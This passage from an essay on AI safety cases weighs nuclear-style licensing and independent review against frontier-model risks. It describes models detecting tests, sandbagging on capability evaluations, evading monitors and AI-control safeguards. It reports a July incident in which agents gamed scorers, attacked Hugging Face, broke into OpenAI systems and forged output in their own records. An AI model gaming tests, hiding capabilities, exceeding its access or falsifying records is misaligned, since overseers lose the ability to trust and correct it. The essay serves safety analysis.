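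Defenders can reply that the nuclear industry didn't start with complete standards either. British operators began using safety cases in 1965, but the nuclear inspectorate did not publish its first principles for power reactors until 1979. Goal-setting law allows this because a company can argue its case before detailed rules exist, and regulators can then write down what they learn from early cases.

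Feakins and colleagues also want industry standards for particular AI hazards, but they oppose a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules. A safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting and to change with it. An argument that is sound for a chatbot could be badly wrong for an agent with access to a company's network.

Some standards could come quite soon. Engineers have decades of experience isolating computers, keeping records that nobody can alter and controlling access to systems. Reviewers could probably agree on good practice in these areas, and on how often a developer should test its filters. But a committee can't set a useful limit on the probability that a model has hidden goals, because nobody knows how to measure that probability.

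This part of the objection will stand until the science improves, because reviewers will be better at rejecting safety cases than at accepting them. METR could notice that Anthropic's February argument had overlooked an important way for AI research to speed up without having a complete theory of AI, but to accept a corrected version with confidence, it would have needed good evidence that Anthropic had overlooked nothing else. An acceptance of a frontier model would therefore mean much less than a DAC does, and the reviewers should say so in the acceptance.

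### A model may recognise a test

A pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

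The July incident is good evidence that models think about how testers will score them. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the proper method. Because of this mistake, many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

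Some agents also interfered with the evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, and more than 7% contained false output that an agent had deliberately produced. The examples the investigators saw were simple trials and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But anyone who reviews a model by reading its test records will need copies that the model can't alter.

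A model that recognises tests also undermines the statistics. If it detects nine trials in ten and behaves better in them, only the remaining tenth are evidence about normal use, so supporting the same claim takes at least ten times as many trials. The tester also doesn't know what fraction the model detects, and it could be all of them.

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases for more capable models, Anthropic assumed that developers could not rule this out. A high score is more reliable than a low one, since faking an ability is much harder than hiding one. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

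ONR has a similar problem with saboteurs, who also adapt to what they think the guards will check. Its inspectors judge whether the plant's defences are good enough against a threat that the government defines, instead of applying ALARP.

Reviewers could treat a capable model in the same way. They would assume that it will try to escape or mislead its developer, and ask whether the safeguards would hold anyway. Researchers call this approach "AI control", and some at AISI have sketched a safety case based on it. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions, which are what a model could most easily fake. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases apart, and that combining them is difficult. Reviewers of a frontier model may have to combine them anyway, because the model under review could also be the adversary.

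OpenAI already does some of the testing this would need. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its training systems, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This tests the safeguards much better than waiting to see whether a model misbehaves, though a model on these teams might hold back too.

Present models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps reviewers detect bad behaviour. In July, the models often wrote quite openly about cheating. OpenAI measures how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because a later model might leave its plans out of its written reasoning. If this measure fell sharply, reviewers should treat the fall as a design change and reopen the parts of the safety case that rely on monitoring.

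The comparison with saboteurs works less well as models improve. Governments can base the threat a reactor must withstand on what real attackers have done, and human attackers don't become much more capable every few months. Reviewers of AI safety protocols would have to revise the assumed threat with each new model. AI control can repair this failure only while the model can't defeat the safeguards. After that, a developer would need good evidence of what the model is trying to do, and current tests can't provide it.

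### No licence stands behind the review

A company that skips GDA still needs a licence from ONR under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 before it installs a reactor, whereas an AI developer that skips an outside review may never have to answer the same questions.

The investigation of the July incident shows how this limits a reviewer. OpenAI let the investigators talk to its staff and read the agents' unedited reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in their report. METR took no payment. But its agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone and whether the planned repairs were adequate.

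It also concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, although the unauthorised messages had begun in May and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. ONR would refuse a GDA that left out systems it had to assess before reaching a judgement. METR and Redwood could have refused too, but the public would then have learned less about the attack.

One reply is that customers, insurers and investors could take the place of a licensing authority. A bank might refuse to buy a model that independent reviewers had not accepted. This could work for products sold to large companies, but it would have done nothing about the model behind most of the July attack, which had no customers.

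The companies may also accept compulsion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. This is encouraging, but a law could require every developer to publish its test results without giving anyone the power to refuse a model.

A licence would be harder to enforce for AI than for reactors. ONR can control a reactor because the reactor is in Britain. A British AI licence could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop a company from training the model in another country. An agent that escaped there could still attack computers in Britain, so the countries where developers train their models would have to do most of the licensing.

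A better review design can't repair this failure, because the developers who most need a review are free to decline one. Voluntary reviews can still show that the method works and give people practice at it.

### Safety cases can become advocacy or paperwork

Some of the criticism applies to reactors as much as to AI. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Engineers already believe in their own designs, so Leveson thinks a safety specialist adds more by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

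Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry found what she feared, in a type of aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

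A one-sided case can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine models in ten are safe, and that a developer can write a convincing case for 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. Someone who reads a convincing case should then be about 93% sure that the model is safe, up from 90% before reading it. If hostile reviewers expose enough bad arguments that only 10% of the unsafe models still have a convincing case, the figure rises to about 99%, so most of the added confidence in this example comes from the review.

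Feakins and colleagues complain instead that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. They argue that much of the AI literature treats a model as safe to release because the developer's tests found nothing wrong with it. In established practice, the safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Airlines trust a jet engine because its designers made careful choices throughout, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. A fuller case for an AI model might start with removing dangerous material from the training data and extend to monitoring after release.

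This criticism is largely right, and the July incident supports it, since the agents' unauthorised messages began in training. Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but those industries' experience doesn't support safety cases that leave out their methods. Likewise, experience with GDA wouldn't support a developer's review process that copied its steps and grades without giving anyone the power to refuse.

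They are less convincing about what AI developers should do instead. Their worked example traces an argument from the top-level claim, that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, down to the evidence, but it has placeholders such as "X%" where the results should be. The example shows how to organise a safety case, but not whether a developer could find good enough evidence for one. They also accept that many of the numerical methods of safety engineering may not work on frontier AI.

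Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that a document which only confirms what its writers already believed is "paper safety". They give a similar answer to Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence expects its suppliers to keep reassessing a system until it is retired.

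These are fair accounts of how safety cases should work. But people can defend almost any method by saying that those who failed with it used it badly, and the Nimrod's safety case failed in an organisation that had rules for doing it well. Anyone defending safety cases has to explain what would prevent the same mistakes next time.

As a safeguard, a second team could write a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous to release. An influential paper on AI safety cases recommended that reviewers read the risk case and the safety case together. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that they were originally designed to replace safety cases. This doesn't show that a risk case would fail alongside a safety case, and adding one would directly answer Leveson's criticism. The second team would need the same access to the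 model and the test records as the team writing the safety case, and none of its members should have a bonus that depends on the release.
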